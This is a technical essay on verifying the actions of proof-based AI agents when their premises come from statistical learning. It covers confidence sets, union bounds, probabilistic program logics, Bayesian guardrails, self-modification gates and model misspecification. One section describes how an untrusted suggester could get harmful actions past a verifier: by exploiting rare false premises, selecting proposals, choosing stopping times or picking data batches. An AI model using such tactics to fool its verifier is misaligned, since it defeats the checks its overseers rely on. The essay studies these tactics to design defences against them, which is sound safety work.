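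In both cases, the expected number of actions with a false premise is at most one. With separate premises, the failures are likely to be scattered. A shared premise usually causes no failures, but in up to one dataset in 1,000 it is false, and then every proof has a false premise. Sharing is therefore better when a single failure would be catastrophic, but worse when the agent could survive a few failures but not hundreds.

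If the agent needs 1,000 separate premises, the designer can give each an uncertainty of one in a million, for a total of 0.001. An L1 inequality about one state-action pair in the houseplant example would then take about 3,443 observations instead of 2,062. The designer has to set these uncertainties in advance, as with the shares of δ for single transitions.

A proof can also tolerate some false premises. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. Suppose each report has an uncertainty of 0.001. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on all 1,000 reports, so the bound on its uncertainty is 1,000 × 0.001, or 1. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats would still hold if 29 reports were false. A refined version of the rule weights each premise's uncertainty by 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest group of premises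 that includes it and whose removal would make the argument invalid. Here k is 30 for each of the 629 reports, so the uncertainty is at most 629 × 0.001 / 30, or about 0.021.

That calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent, an assumption Adams and Levine regard as inductive, not logical. For example, if an agent has two sensors, either sensor's data would be enough to show that an action is safe, and each premise has an uncertainty of 0.01, then the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 0.01. Multiplying the two uncertainties would give 0.0001, but that requires a further premise that the sensors fail independently.

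### Carrying δ through a formal proof

A designer would want the formal system to carry the allowance for error along with each conclusion. Ordinary Hoare logic proves statements of the form "if Φ holds before program c runs, Ψ holds afterwards". Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, add a number β to this:

⊢_β c : Φ ⟹ Ψ

This means that if Φ holds at the start, Ψ holds at the end except with probability at most β. The values of β add up when two programs run in sequence, and also when we combine two conclusions about the same program. If a loop runs at most k times and each iteration fails with probability at most β, the whole loop fails with probability at most kβ. Φ and Ψ contain no probabilities, so most of the proof is ordinary logic. Probability enters only where the program draws a random sample.

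The suggester-verifier agent fits this format. Its program draws data from the true model, computes the confidence set, calls the suggester, checks the proof and acts. Drawing the data adds δ to the bound on the failure probability, because the resulting confidence set excludes the true model with probability at most δ. The other steps add nothing. The logic also allows calls to external procedures whose code is unavailable and which can adapt to earlier outputs. The suggester can be one of these, so for any suggester, the action is at least as good as the fallback with probability at least 1 − δ.

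In this formulation, δ is a probability over the whole run, from collecting the data to acting. If the program started after the data was collected, no random draw would remain for δ to apply to. The logic therefore makes it hard to mistake coverage for the probability that a particular premise is true.

Barthe and colleagues also show how to translate these proofs into standard Hoare logic. The translation replaces each random draw with an ordinary step assumed to succeed, and adds the draw's probability of failure to a counter. A small verifier could therefore handle these probabilities with little more than addition, provided the coverage theorem has been proved separately.

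One of their examples resembles the agent's problem. To protect private data, an algorithm adds random noise to each option's score and picks the option with the highest noisy score. The proof allows each of the n noise terms a probability of β/n of being large, so all of them are small except with probability at most β. It then uses ordinary logic to show that, when they are all small, the chosen option's true score is close to the best. *Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* (2021) extends the approach to programs that take other programs as inputs, and includes a logic for proving bounds on averages, which is the form of the fallback-minus-δ guarantee.

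*Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs* (Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga, 2022) presents another logic, which describes what a program may conclude from a hypothesis test after the data are in. A test of whether two drugs differ in their effects, for example, calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no difference. When the p-value is small, a proof in belief Hoare logic can establish that the program has a statistical belief that the drugs differ, but not that they do differ. The paper defines this belief as knowledge that at least one of three things is true: the hypothesis is correct, the sample was unluckily far from the population, or the population doesn't meet the test's requirements.

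A learned premise could take the same form. The verifier can know that m is in C(d) unless the data were unlucky or violated the assumptions behind the set, but it can't know this without those exceptions.

However, the p-values in belief Hoare logic are not error allowances. Suppose one test compares drug 1 with drug 2 and another compares drug 1 with drug 3. In the logic, the p-value for the claim that drug 1 differs from at least one of the others is at most the sum of the two tests' p-values. For the claim that it differs from both, the combined p-value is at most the smaller of the two. This bounds the chance of getting both results if neither difference exists. But if drug 1 differs from drug 3 and not from drug 2, the chance of wrongly accepting that it differs from both can be as high as the first test's p-value, which may be the larger one. A designer therefore couldn't use the combined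 p-value as δ.

The logic is more useful for making assumptions explicit. Programmers have to state how the data arose and whether they have run other tests, which makes it harder to report only the best of many results. *StatWhy* (2024) turned the pen-and-paper method into a software tool, and *Why3-py* (Tanaka and Kawamoto, 2026) extended it to Python programs.

In one of Tanaka and Kawamoto's examples, a program combines p-values from three studies of a medicine's possible harm. The program runs normally, but their verification tool rejects it because the programmer hasn't declared that the studies are free of publication bias, the tendency to publish significant results more often. The tool checks whether the programmer has stated the assumption, but its truth has to be justified separately. A verifier could similarly reject any confidence set that came without a list of its assumptions.

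### The Bayesian alternative

To calculate the probability that a premise is true given the recorded data, an agent needs a prior, which is the probability of each possible model before seeing the data. Using Bayes' theorem, the agent multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability of the data under that model, then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

The owner watered dry soil 50 times, 40 of them successfully, which gave a range for p from about 0.61 to 0.99. With a prior that treats all values of p as equally likely, the posterior probability that p is in this range is more than 99%. If the owner had instead read that p is exactly 0.6 for this kind of plant, and gave that value a prior probability of one half, with the other half spread evenly over all values, the posterior probability from the same record would be about 93%, although the method's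 coverage is at least 95% in both cases.

A Bayesian agent doesn't need a set. Its suggester could prove that the action's expected utility, averaged over the posterior, is at least as high as the fallback's. The proof would involve no δ, and the posterior would need no correction for how the agent chose its actions or when it stopped collecting data. *Bayesian Separation Logic* (2025) provides a Hoare logic for programs that compute posteriors, so a verifier could check such proofs formally.

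But the guarantee would hold only on average over true models drawn from the prior, not for any given model. If the prior gives little weight to the possibility that watering is harmful, an agent whose plant is harmed by watering may keep watering it for a long time.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a posterior more cautiously. They assume that one of the possible theories about the world is right, but they don't know which. If most theories disagree with it, following the majority can lead to the wrong decision. The highest estimate of harm from any theory, however, is always at least as high as the right theory's. Because using the highest estimate across all theories would block almost everything, they consider only the theories that remain plausible given the data.

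Their argument relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability. This holds at all times at once, and the data don't have to be i.i.d. The bound holds because the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior doesn't increase on average as data arrive, so it is unlikely ever to reach 1/δ times its starting value, just as a gambler in a fair game is unlikely to multiply a stake a hundredfold.

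It follows that if an agent keeps every theory whose posterior is at least δ times its prior, the true theory will remain in this set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. This is again a coverage guarantee, because the true theory is fixed and the probability is over the data. A posterior can therefore produce a confidence set whose coverage holds even if the prior is inaccurate, as long as the prior gives the true theory some weight. If the agent reasons from this set, its premise is that the set contains the true theory, which is again either true or false.

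Bengio and colleagues use a slightly different set. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set always contains the true theory. When it does, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is an upper limit on the true probability of harm. With 1,024 theories given equal prior probability and δ = 0.01, α has to be below about one in 100,000.

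Another theorem, for i.i.d. data, needs no α. The agent looks for the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough observations, that theory's estimate of harm is never below the true one. But the theorem doesn't establish how many observations are enough, so a verifier can't tell when to start relying on it.

In their experiment, an agent chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. There were 1,024 possible reward patterns, all equally likely at the start. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. Intermediate values performed much like a simpler guardrail that averaged the risk over the posterior.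 The theorem gave little practical advantage here, because the guardrail was too cautious to be useful at the values of α the theorem covers.

Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution among the open problems. Another is that exact posteriors usually take too much computation, and the paper's bounds don't allow for errors in a neural network's approximation. Most fundamentally, the bounds assume that the true theory has a prior above zero, which is a form of realizability.

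A later proposal moves further from the true model. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system trained to approximate a posterior over statements about the world. A guardrail withholds an answer when the answer's predicted risk exceeds the risk of not answering by more than a set amount, and withholding can trigger a safe fallback. They argue that, under assumptions about training, the system is unlikely to learn to underestimate harm in a coordinated way.

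The safety guarantee is relative to the posterior, and it doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data. In a proof-based agent, δ is the allowance for those mistakes. The guarantee addresses the danger of a predictor with its own goals, so it couldn't replace a confidence set.

### Premises that a successor will learn

A proof-based agent might build a successor that continues to collect data. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, considers a related case in which an agent lets its successor add premises from the successor's sensors if the agent believes the sensors are sound, meaning that whatever they report is true. A learning algorithm can be treated as a sensor that reports "the true model is in this set" and is sound only with probability 1 − δ.

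This doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, a limit on a theory's ability to prove its own soundness that Fallenstein and Soares studied. By Löb's theorem, a theory T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ.

Suppose the successor uses T and a reported premise s to prove φ, the statement that some action is acceptable. T by itself then proves "if s, then φ". To trust the action, the parent has to establish that this conditional is true, which requires trusting T, and that s is true, which requires trusting the sensor. Replacing the sensor with a learning algorithm affects only the trust in s. More data can make δ smaller, but the parent still can't prove that T's theorems are true.

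In the original design, the parent has to prove that building the successor is at least as good as the fallback. If the successor will later rely on a newly learned premise with failure probability δ′, the earlier argument guarantees only the fallback's value minus δ′. The parent could still approve the successor if it can prove that learning will bring an average gain of at least δ′. Otherwise, the designer would have to relax the target theorem to permit a small loss.

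These losses add up over a long line of successors, so their allowances would need a finite total, as with δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on. A successor that uses only its parent's existing confidence set adds no new loss, because both rely on the same premise.

Another approach drops the requirement for proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study agents that maximise expected utility according to their own beliefs. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observation. They define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify the other.

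Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. It assumes that the environment is fair, meaning that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and not on whether the agent rewrote itself to produce it. Any plan that includes self-modification then has the same utility as some plan that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

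Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a realistic agent can't work out all its future choices in advance. They prove a similar theorem for an agent that makes one choice at a time, but it needs much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification can change the response to only one observation, and the agent's separate choices must not conflict. The agent must also value its best later action at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that action was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe all the results as sketches.

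These theorems avoid the Löbian obstacle but are weaker than the target theorem. An agent with a badly mistaken prior could meet their conditions and see no reason to change itself while doing worse than its fallback. It calculates its expected utilities from its own beliefs, and coverage can't show that those beliefs are accurate.

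## Can an untrusted proposer exploit the premise's rare errors?

New facts can support further conclusions, but they can't undo one that already follows from the premises. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and probabilistic reasoning doesn't have it. For example, it is reasonable to give a fair coin toss an even chance of heads until you see it land tails.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff noted in their 2013 draft on tiling agents that this causes trouble for the split between suggester and verifier. The original safety argument works for any suggester, because choosing which proofs to submit can't make a proved statement false. If the suggester submits gambles instead, it can change their average outcome by choosing which ones to submit.

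### A coin that the suggester has seen

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example, an action pays $50 if a coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails. The verifier accepts any action with a proof that its expected payoff is more than $20. The coin is fair, so the expected payoff is $30 and the proof is valid. But suppose the suggester has already seen the coin and proposes the action only when the coin has landed tails. The agent then gets $10 every time it takes the action.

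The $30 is an average over all tosses, but the agent acts only on the tosses that the suggester selects. A designer who knew how the suggester selects tosses could program the verifier to treat each proposal as evidence of tails. That would require a reliable model of the suggester, which the design is supposed to make unnecessary.

A set of models avoids the problem if it includes both possibilities. Suppose the coin has landed heads in one model and tails in another, and the proof must hold in both. The action pays only $10 in the tails model, so the proof fails and the agent takes its fallback. Learning how the coin landed would remove one model from the set, and any statement that was true in every model would still be true in those that remain. Reasoning from the set is therefore monotonic. As long as the true model is in the set, no new fact can overturn a conclusion, including the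 fact that the suggester chose to make this proposal.

This works only if the set treats everything the suggester might know as unknown. A transition model in which watering dry soil succeeds with probability 0.8 still treats the outcome as random, but the suggester might be able to predict it. If watering fails mainly on humid days, a suggester with a humidity forecast could propose watering only on those days, and the agent would do badly even if 0.8 were exactly right as an average. The designer can prevent this by including the forecast in the observation o, so that the theorem is about humid days in particular, or by keeping the forecast from the suggester.

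The other weakness is the assumption that the true model is in the set. This assumption fails with probability up to δ, and a proposer that can tell when it has failed is in the same position as one that has seen how the coin landed.

### How selection concentrates the errors

Let F be the event that the premise is false, and L the event that the verifier licenses an action other than the fallback. Both can happen together with probability at most δ, because F alone has probability at most δ. Dividing by the probability of L gives

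P(F | L) ≤ δ / P(L)

With δ = 0.01 and a gate that opens on 90% of datasets, at most 1.1% of licensed actions rest on a false premise. If the gate opens on only 2% of datasets, the limit is 50%.

A suggester can nearly reach this limit without being hostile. In the earlier example, a manufacturer collects fresh data for each of 10,000 watering machines. Suppose that watering dry soil helps only 100 of the plants and harms the others. The suggester proposes watering in every home, and the proof succeeds for all 100 plants that benefit. The data are misleading for 1% of the other 9,900, so the proof also succeeds for 99 plants that watering will harm. The verifier licenses watering in 199 homes, about 2% of the total, and the premise is false in nearly half of those.

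A hostile suggester that knew enough botany to recognise the 99 misleading datasets could propose watering only in those homes, and every licensed action would then rest on a false premise. No δ above zero limits P(F | L) for every suggester, because a suggester can always lower P(L) by making fewer proposals.

On average, at most 100 of the 10,000 machines have a false premise, whatever the suggester does, so the guarantee of the fallback's value minus δ still holds. But a hostile suggester can search for the most damaging action that a false premise permits, so a designer who distrusts the suggester should treat δ as the probability of the worst outcome the agent could cause.

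If the designer knows roughly how often the gate opens, they can use the bound to choose δ. To keep P(F | L) below 1% with a gate that opens on 2% of datasets, δ has to be 0.0002. In the five-state houseplant example, this takes about 2,845 observations of each state-action pair instead of 2,062.

### Choices that would let the suggester raise δ

All of this assumes that F has probability at most δ. If the suggester can influence how the confidence set is built, that assumption can fail too.

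One way a suggester can exploit these errors is by choosing which state-action pairs or policies a proof relies on. Suppose the designer gives each of the ten state-action pairs its own 99% set, without dividing δ among them. The chance that at least one set is wrong can then be as high as 10%, and a suggester can look for a plan that depends on the wrong one. Separate estimates for whole policies have the same problem. The five-state example has 2⁵ = 32 policies that assign one action to each state. If the designer computes a 99% lower bound on each policy's value, and the errors are independent, there is about a 28% chance that at least one bound is too high. That bound may well belong to the policy that looks best.

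The remedy is a set that covers all pairs at once, like the sets built from counts earlier. A policy's value depends only on the model, so if the whole transition table is in the set, the bounds for all 32 policies hold simultaneously. This includes any policy the suggester chooses after studying the data, and it requires no additional δ.

The suggester must also not control which data the verifier uses. If it can choose among 100 separate batches of observations, each with a 1% chance of being misleading, there is a 63% chance that at least one is misleading. The verifier therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which rows of the log to use. The suggester may still influence which actions the agent tries next, because a union bound over counts, like UCRL2's, allows for that, but it must not be able to discard the results.

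Choosing the formula for the bound after seeing the data can also raise the failure probability, from 1% to 3% if the designer chooses among three valid 99% rules. To use all three, the designer can give each rule a third of the allowed failure probability δ and keep the models that all three confidence sets contain.

This doesn't extend to an open-ended choice of model class. The structural premises that shrank the sets for the job queue and the Mars rover came from people who understood those systems. If a suggester could add such a premise after seeing the data, it could look for one that fits the record and supports its preferred action. The designer has to fix the class beforehand, or at least fix a list of classes and divide δ among them.

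### Stopping when the data look right

Deciding when to stop collecting data is a less obvious way to influence the set. Statistical model checkers for MDPs usually work in a loop, collecting samples and solving the resulting interval MDP until the bounds on the answer are close enough together. The final sample size therefore depends on the data, but the guarantee that an ordinary interval fails with probability at most δ holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that most published methods use the full δ in every round, and cites six papers whose correctness proofs are invalid for this reason.

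The problem provably affects every standard interval that contains the observed frequency and shrinks at the usual rate. The proof uses the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far an average strays from its true value as the sample grows. For some true probabilities, and any sufficiently small δ, the interval is certain to exclude the true probability at some sample size. A proposer that controls when sampling stops could wait until this happens.

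A hostile proposer may have to wait a very long time for a wrong interval. Suppose the true probability is one half and the agent recalculates a 99% Hoeffding interval after every sample, from the thousandth to the millionth. The chance of at least one wrong interval is roughly 4%, compared with the allowed 1%. Kueffner and colleagues found no case in which existing tools based on Hoeffding's inequality reliably failed, because the inequality is so conservative. But those tools stop when the answer is precise enough, so this finding doesn't cover a proposer who stops when the answer is wrong.

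A confidence sequence is a series of confidence sets, one for each sample size, with a joint guarantee:

P(for every n, the true distribution is in C_n) ≥ 1 − δ

This bound is time-uniform, so it allows any stopping rule. Kueffner and colleagues require bounds that hold at every sample size and for every possible assignment of values to the next states. This especially suits a proof-based agent, because the suggester can look at the data before deciding when to stop and what to prove.

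One of their constructions uses an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible probability q. If q is the true value, the game is fair, so the gambler's money reaches 1/δ times the starting amount with probability at most δ. The confidence sequence drops every q for which the gambler has won more than that. In the simplest version, after k successes in n trials, the set keeps each q that satisfies

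(n choose k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(n−k) ≥ δ / (n + 1)

The left side is the probability of getting exactly k successes if q is the true success rate, so a verifier can check the condition with a few lines of arithmetic. For 40 successes in 50 waterings, with δ = 0.05, the condition gives a range from 0.59 to 0.93. The Clopper-Pearson range was 0.66 to 0.90, but it was valid only if the owner had decided on 50 waterings in advance. The new range also lies above 0.5, so the proof that watering beats leaving the plant alone still succeeds, however often the owner looked at the results.

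Making the bound time-uniform loosens it more for rare events. After 2,062 trials without soggy soil, an allowance of 0.001 capped the daily probability of soggy soil at 0.33%. The time-uniform cap is 0.70%, and lowering it to 0.33% takes about 4,580 trials.

In theory, the correction for repeated looks grows very slowly with the number of samples. The width of a fixed-sample interval is proportional to √(ln(1/δ)/n). The best possible confidence sequence adds a term proportional to ln ln n to the logarithm, and ln ln n is only 2.6 after a million samples. Giving each sample size its own share of δ adds a term proportional to ln n, which is 13.8 for the same million samples. Halving the share at each look can be much worse. If the agent looks after every 100 samples, the margin of a Hoeffding interval never falls below about 0.059, because the shrinking share cancels the benefit of more data.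 Ashok and colleagues' algorithm also halved the share, but it avoided this problem by collecting more samples in each successive round.

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on 16 benchmark models, counting the samples each needed for a precise answer relative to the best method for that model. The only earlier method they considered sound, by Ashok and colleagues, needed 50 times as many samples on average, even after Kueffner's team fixed a bug in how its code divided δ. The best new method needed 1.3 times as many. It bounds the expected value of the next state directly instead of bounding each transition separately. Some of the improvement came from updating the bounds after every sample and using them to decide where to sample next. At least for these models, better statistics and sampling saved more samples than the stronger guarantee added.

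### Fresh data for a frozen proposal

A stricter remedy is to make the suggester commit to a proposal before the agent collects the data used to check it. This prevents the suggester from picking a proposal because the existing data happen to favour it. The verifier also needs data only for the premise that the proof uses. If the true success rate of watering dry soil is 0.8, then 75 fresh waterings give at least a 90% chance of confirming, with δ = 0.01, that the rate is above 0.5. By contrast, learning the whole transition table took more than 20,000 observations.

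Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, sets out similar conditions for deciding whether an AI system should replace itself with a proposed successor. The comparison has to use fresh test cases chosen after the successor is fixed, and subtract an allowance for differences between testing and deployment. Rerunning a randomised judge on the same test cases doesn't help if the proposer has already adapted to them.

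The error budget must also cover repeated attempts. In Lu's example, a checker wrongly accepts a bad candidate with probability 1/4. If the suggester gets three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 37/64, or about 58%. Taking a majority vote of the three checks instead lowers the chance to about 16%. Lu also gives a general rule for checks that wrongly accept a bad candidate with probability at most 1/3. With 100 candidates, a majority vote of 167 independent checks per candidate keeps the chance of any wrong acceptance below 1%. The 100 include rejected candidates, since each could have been wrongly accepted.

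### Replacing the proof with a test

If the agent collects fresh data for every proposal, it may not need a proof about the proposal. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025; described here from the 2026 revision) takes this approach to self-modification. A Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) uses a statistical test where Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof. The SGM accepts a change only if the test shows that the change raises the average score on a fixed evaluation.

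Before test k, the system freezes the current version, the candidate, the scoring rule and the test itself. It also sets an error allowance α_k. The test must satisfy the following condition whenever the candidate is not an improvement:

P(the test accepts candidate k | everything known before test k) ≤ α_k

The condition covers the suggester's selection because "everything known" includes the suggester's reasons for choosing this candidate. If the allowances never add up to more than δ, the probability that the system ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ. The proof averages the condition over all possible histories and then applies the union bound, so the tests don't need to be independent. If the scoring rule also stays the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system's true average score never falls.

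One way to set the allowances when the number of tests is unknown is

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

These allowances add up to δ, because each equals δ/k − δ/(k + 1) and everything except the first δ cancels in the sum. The first test gets δ/2 and the tenth gets δ/110. Failed tests use up their allowances too, and restarting the program must not reset k. The allowances may depend on earlier results, so the system could save more of its budget for a promising proposal, but it has to set each allowance before seeing that test's data.

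Later tests need modestly more data. Suppose a candidate's true gain is 0.05 on a score between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.01. To have a 90% chance of accepting the candidate, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality needs about 11,700 paired comparisons if the candidate is the first one tested, 16,700 if it is the tenth, and 27,000 if it is the thousandth.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a program that estimates integrals. Each proposal changed how finely the program divided the range of integration, and the score was the share of 36 problems it solved within a given error tolerance. They compared several policies, running 2,000 simulated histories of 40 rounds at each tolerance. One policy, screening alone, accepted a change if it did better on eight sampled problems. The other active policies followed this screening with a longer test, either at a fixed 5% level or with SGM's shrinking allowances.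 They also ran four sets of 2,000 synthetic histories, with known gains or losses and noisy observations, and reported those results for the two policies with longer tests. The table shows the share of histories in which a policy accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement.

| Experiment | Screening alone | 5% test each time | SGM | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration, tolerance 0.001 | 76.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
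| Integration, tolerance 0.0001 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Synthetic, gains up to 0.25 | – | 3.95% | 0.15% | – |
| Same, success makes later gains likelier | – | 3.35% | 0.20% | – |
| Synthetic, gains up to 0.10 | – | 3.95% | 0.15% | – |
| Same, success makes later gains likelier | – | 3.90% | 0.15% | – |

A separate implementation of standard error-spending gave the same results as SGM in every run, as expected, because both use the same statistical rule.

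The results support testing on fresh data more strongly than they support SGM's particular budget. At the looser tolerance, screening alone often accepted harmful changes, and both kinds of longer test prevented this. SGM used about nine times as many comparisons as screening and finished with a score of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for screening and 47.2% for rejecting every change. In the synthetic runs, the error rate of the 5% tests stayed below 5% over the whole history, although this isn't guaranteed. Almost all their errors were accepting changes that made no difference. SGM made fewer errors but also missed more improvements. When gains were at most 0.10, its final score was about a quarter of that of the 5% tests.

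This is partly because small improvements are hard to detect with the 512 observations allowed per test. SGM's tenth test had a 4.6% chance of accepting a change with a gain of 0.10, and no valid test with that allowance could have exceeded 14.6%. No suggester in these experiments tried to get bad changes accepted, so the evidence that SGM would withstand one that did comes from the theorem.

In a small experiment with an image classifier, a check on fresh data kept the system from adopting a change that barely helped. In each round, the proposer trained several versions of the classifier and picked the one that did best on a development set. The first round's pick gained 11.7 percentage points on that set and 11.9 on 25,000 fresh draws from a separate pool of images, so the system adopted it. The second round's pick gained 0.43 points on the development set but lost 0.02 on the fresh draws,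 so the system rejected it. On a final set of images that had played no part in either decision, the rejected version was only 0.04 points better than the one it would have replaced. Most of its gain on the development set probably came from picking the best of several similar candidates.

The revised paper also treats an earlier 40-round history on the same kind of images as exploratory, and says the plotted bounds for two other tasks don't justify the acceptances originally reported there. On one of those tasks, a measured gain of about 2 percentage points had a lower confidence bound of −66. A verifier that recomputed the bounds would have caught the unjustified acceptances.

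### When a proof is worth more than a test

SGM compares complete candidates by running them, so it can only test those that are safe to try. That is reasonable for an image classifier on stored photographs but not for an action that might flood a basement. A proof from a confidence set can apply to a plan that nobody has carried out, because the data concern single transitions and the proof derives what they imply together.

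Proofs can also share one confidence set, so a new proof uses no more of δ. SGM, by contrast, has to collect new evidence for every candidate. Wu and colleagues show that if there is a fixed limit on how strongly any one test's data can favour an improvement over no improvement, the expected number of acceptances is finite, so the system almost surely stops accepting changes eventually. The result gives no useful estimate of when this will happen. In their synthetic experiments, it limits the expected number of acceptances only to 2⁵¹² times δ.

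In return, SGM needs far weaker assumptions about the world. It needs only fresh samples from the evaluation the designer cares about, with no list of states, no Markov property and no claim that the true dynamics belong to some class. But its guarantee is only as good as that evaluation. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a series of updates that each raise a benchmark score while making the system worse. The benchmark has a time limit, and the program starts out solving every task too slowly to count. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another at all. With 20 tasks, the benchmark score rises from 0 to 10 over ten updates, while the number of tasks the program can eventually solve falls from 20 to 10.

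### Proposals that depend on the verdict

Moser and colleagues also prove a limit that no amount of data can remove. If arbitrary programs can be proposed as updates, no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Some program will run a copy of the gate on its own code, then behave badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Making the gate random doesn't help if it must be right with probability at least two-thirds on every program. Such a program still exists if the gate's code is hidden, though it is harder for a proposer to find.

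A proof-based agent avoids accepting such a program by sometimes rejecting good ones. If the proof rules are sound and the premises are true, no proof can show that the program is an improvement once accepted, so the verifier rejects it, although the program would then have behaved well. Moser and colleagues show that any sound proof-checking gate misses infinitely many real improvements. In the suggester-verifier design, the agent simply continues with its fallback after each miss.

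## What if the data are not i.i.d. or the true dynamics lie outside the model class?

A premise can be false because the sample was unrepresentative, and δ bounds the probability of that. It can also be false because no model in the class describes the world. Neither a smaller δ nor a longer log protects against this second kind of failure.

### The condition behind the bounds

Earlier sections treated the outcomes for each state-action pair as i.i.d. The history as a whole is not, because tomorrow's soil depends on today's and the agent's choices depend on what it has seen. The sets built from counts need only this condition at every step:

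P(next state is s′ | everything so far) = p(s′ | s, a)

Here s and a are the current state and action, and "everything so far" includes all earlier states and actions and anything else that influenced the choice of a. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, build the condition into their definition of the learning problem, in which the agent always knows its current state and the next state comes from a fixed distribution for that state and action.

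This is enough because we could draw a list of i.i.d. outcomes for each pair in advance and give the agent the next entry whenever it tries that pair, without changing the probabilities of its experience. However the agent chooses its actions, the n outcomes it has seen for a pair are the first n entries on that pair's list, so a union bound over n covers them.

Other proofs use martingales, which are running totals whose expected change at each step, given the past, is zero. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) uses Azuma's inequality for martingales instead of the Weissman inequality because outcomes within one trajectory may depend on each other. *Markovian Nonconvex ADMM for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses martingales, and excludes resets from its counts because a reset doesn't draw the next state from the true distribution for that state-action pair.

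The condition combines three assumptions about the world. The state must be fully observed, which fails if a flatmate secretly waters the plant. The process must be Markov, which fails if last week's fertiliser still affects the soil and the state doesn't include it. And the probabilities must not drift, as they would if the pot's drainage slowly clogged. The words "anything else that influenced the choice" cover cases such as an owner who watered only after hearing a forecast of dry weather. The log then records only watering before dry weather, and an agent without the forecast can't expect the same results.

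For sets built from counts, this condition implies realizability, because the class contains every table on the listed states. With a Gaussian process, the dynamics must also have norm at most B.

### A robot that can't see the weather

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a ramp outside a warehouse. It never slips on dry days. On wet days, which are 5% of all days, it slips on 20% of crossings. The robot can't observe whether the day is wet, so its model has a single slip probability p. Its average slip rate over all days is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%.

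After 100 slips in 10,000 crossings on separate days, the 99% Clopper-Pearson interval for p is about 0.76% to 1.29%. Suppose one slip is harmless but two in a row tip over the load. The model treats crossings as independent, so it gives two slips in two crossings a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Even the worst model in the interval gives 0.00017. If both crossings are on the same day, the true probability is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.002, which is twenty times the estimate. A suggester could therefore give a valid proof of the false conclusion that the risk is below 0.001.

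More data would move the conclusion further from the truth, even though the premise would become more precise. After a million crossings, the interval would be about 0.97% to 1.03%, and the risk under the worst model would be 0.00011.

If the weather on different days is independent, the outcomes in this log are i.i.d., and the interval correctly describes the first crossing of any day. The error comes from using the same p for a second crossing. The sampling condition therefore has to hold both when the agent collects the data and when it acts.

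With several crossings a day, the interval itself becomes unreliable. If the 10,000 crossings came from 100 days with 100 crossings each, the result would depend mainly on how many of those days were wet. A nominal 99% interval would then miss the true average, 1%, more than half the time.

The size and direction of the error also depend on the event. Under the model, the chance of at least one slip in ten crossings on one day is 9.6%, while the true chance is 4.5%. The chance of at least three slips is 0.011% under the model, but the true chance is 1.6%, about 140 times higher. A designer who checked only the chance of at least one slip would conclude that the model overestimates the risk.

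A larger state would solve this particular problem if it recorded whether the robot has slipped today and, if not, how many times it has crossed safely. A slip proves that the day is wet, and each safe crossing makes a dry day more likely, so this record contains everything the robot's experience can reveal about the weather. But someone first has to suspect that there is a hidden cause that lasts for a day.

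### Agents inside the world they model

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that an agent in the real world can't count on having a true model. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold every possible version of the game in his head, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to understand. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store even one exact description of it. An exact model would also have to include Emmy herself, down to the model in her head.

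Demski and Garrabrant point out that without realizability, a Bayesian agent's posterior can oscillate forever, its probabilities can be miscalibrated, and its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad. Its predictions are still never much worse overall than those of any hypothesis it considers, with a margin that depends on the hypothesis's prior probability, but this guarantee doesn't help much if all the hypotheses are bad.

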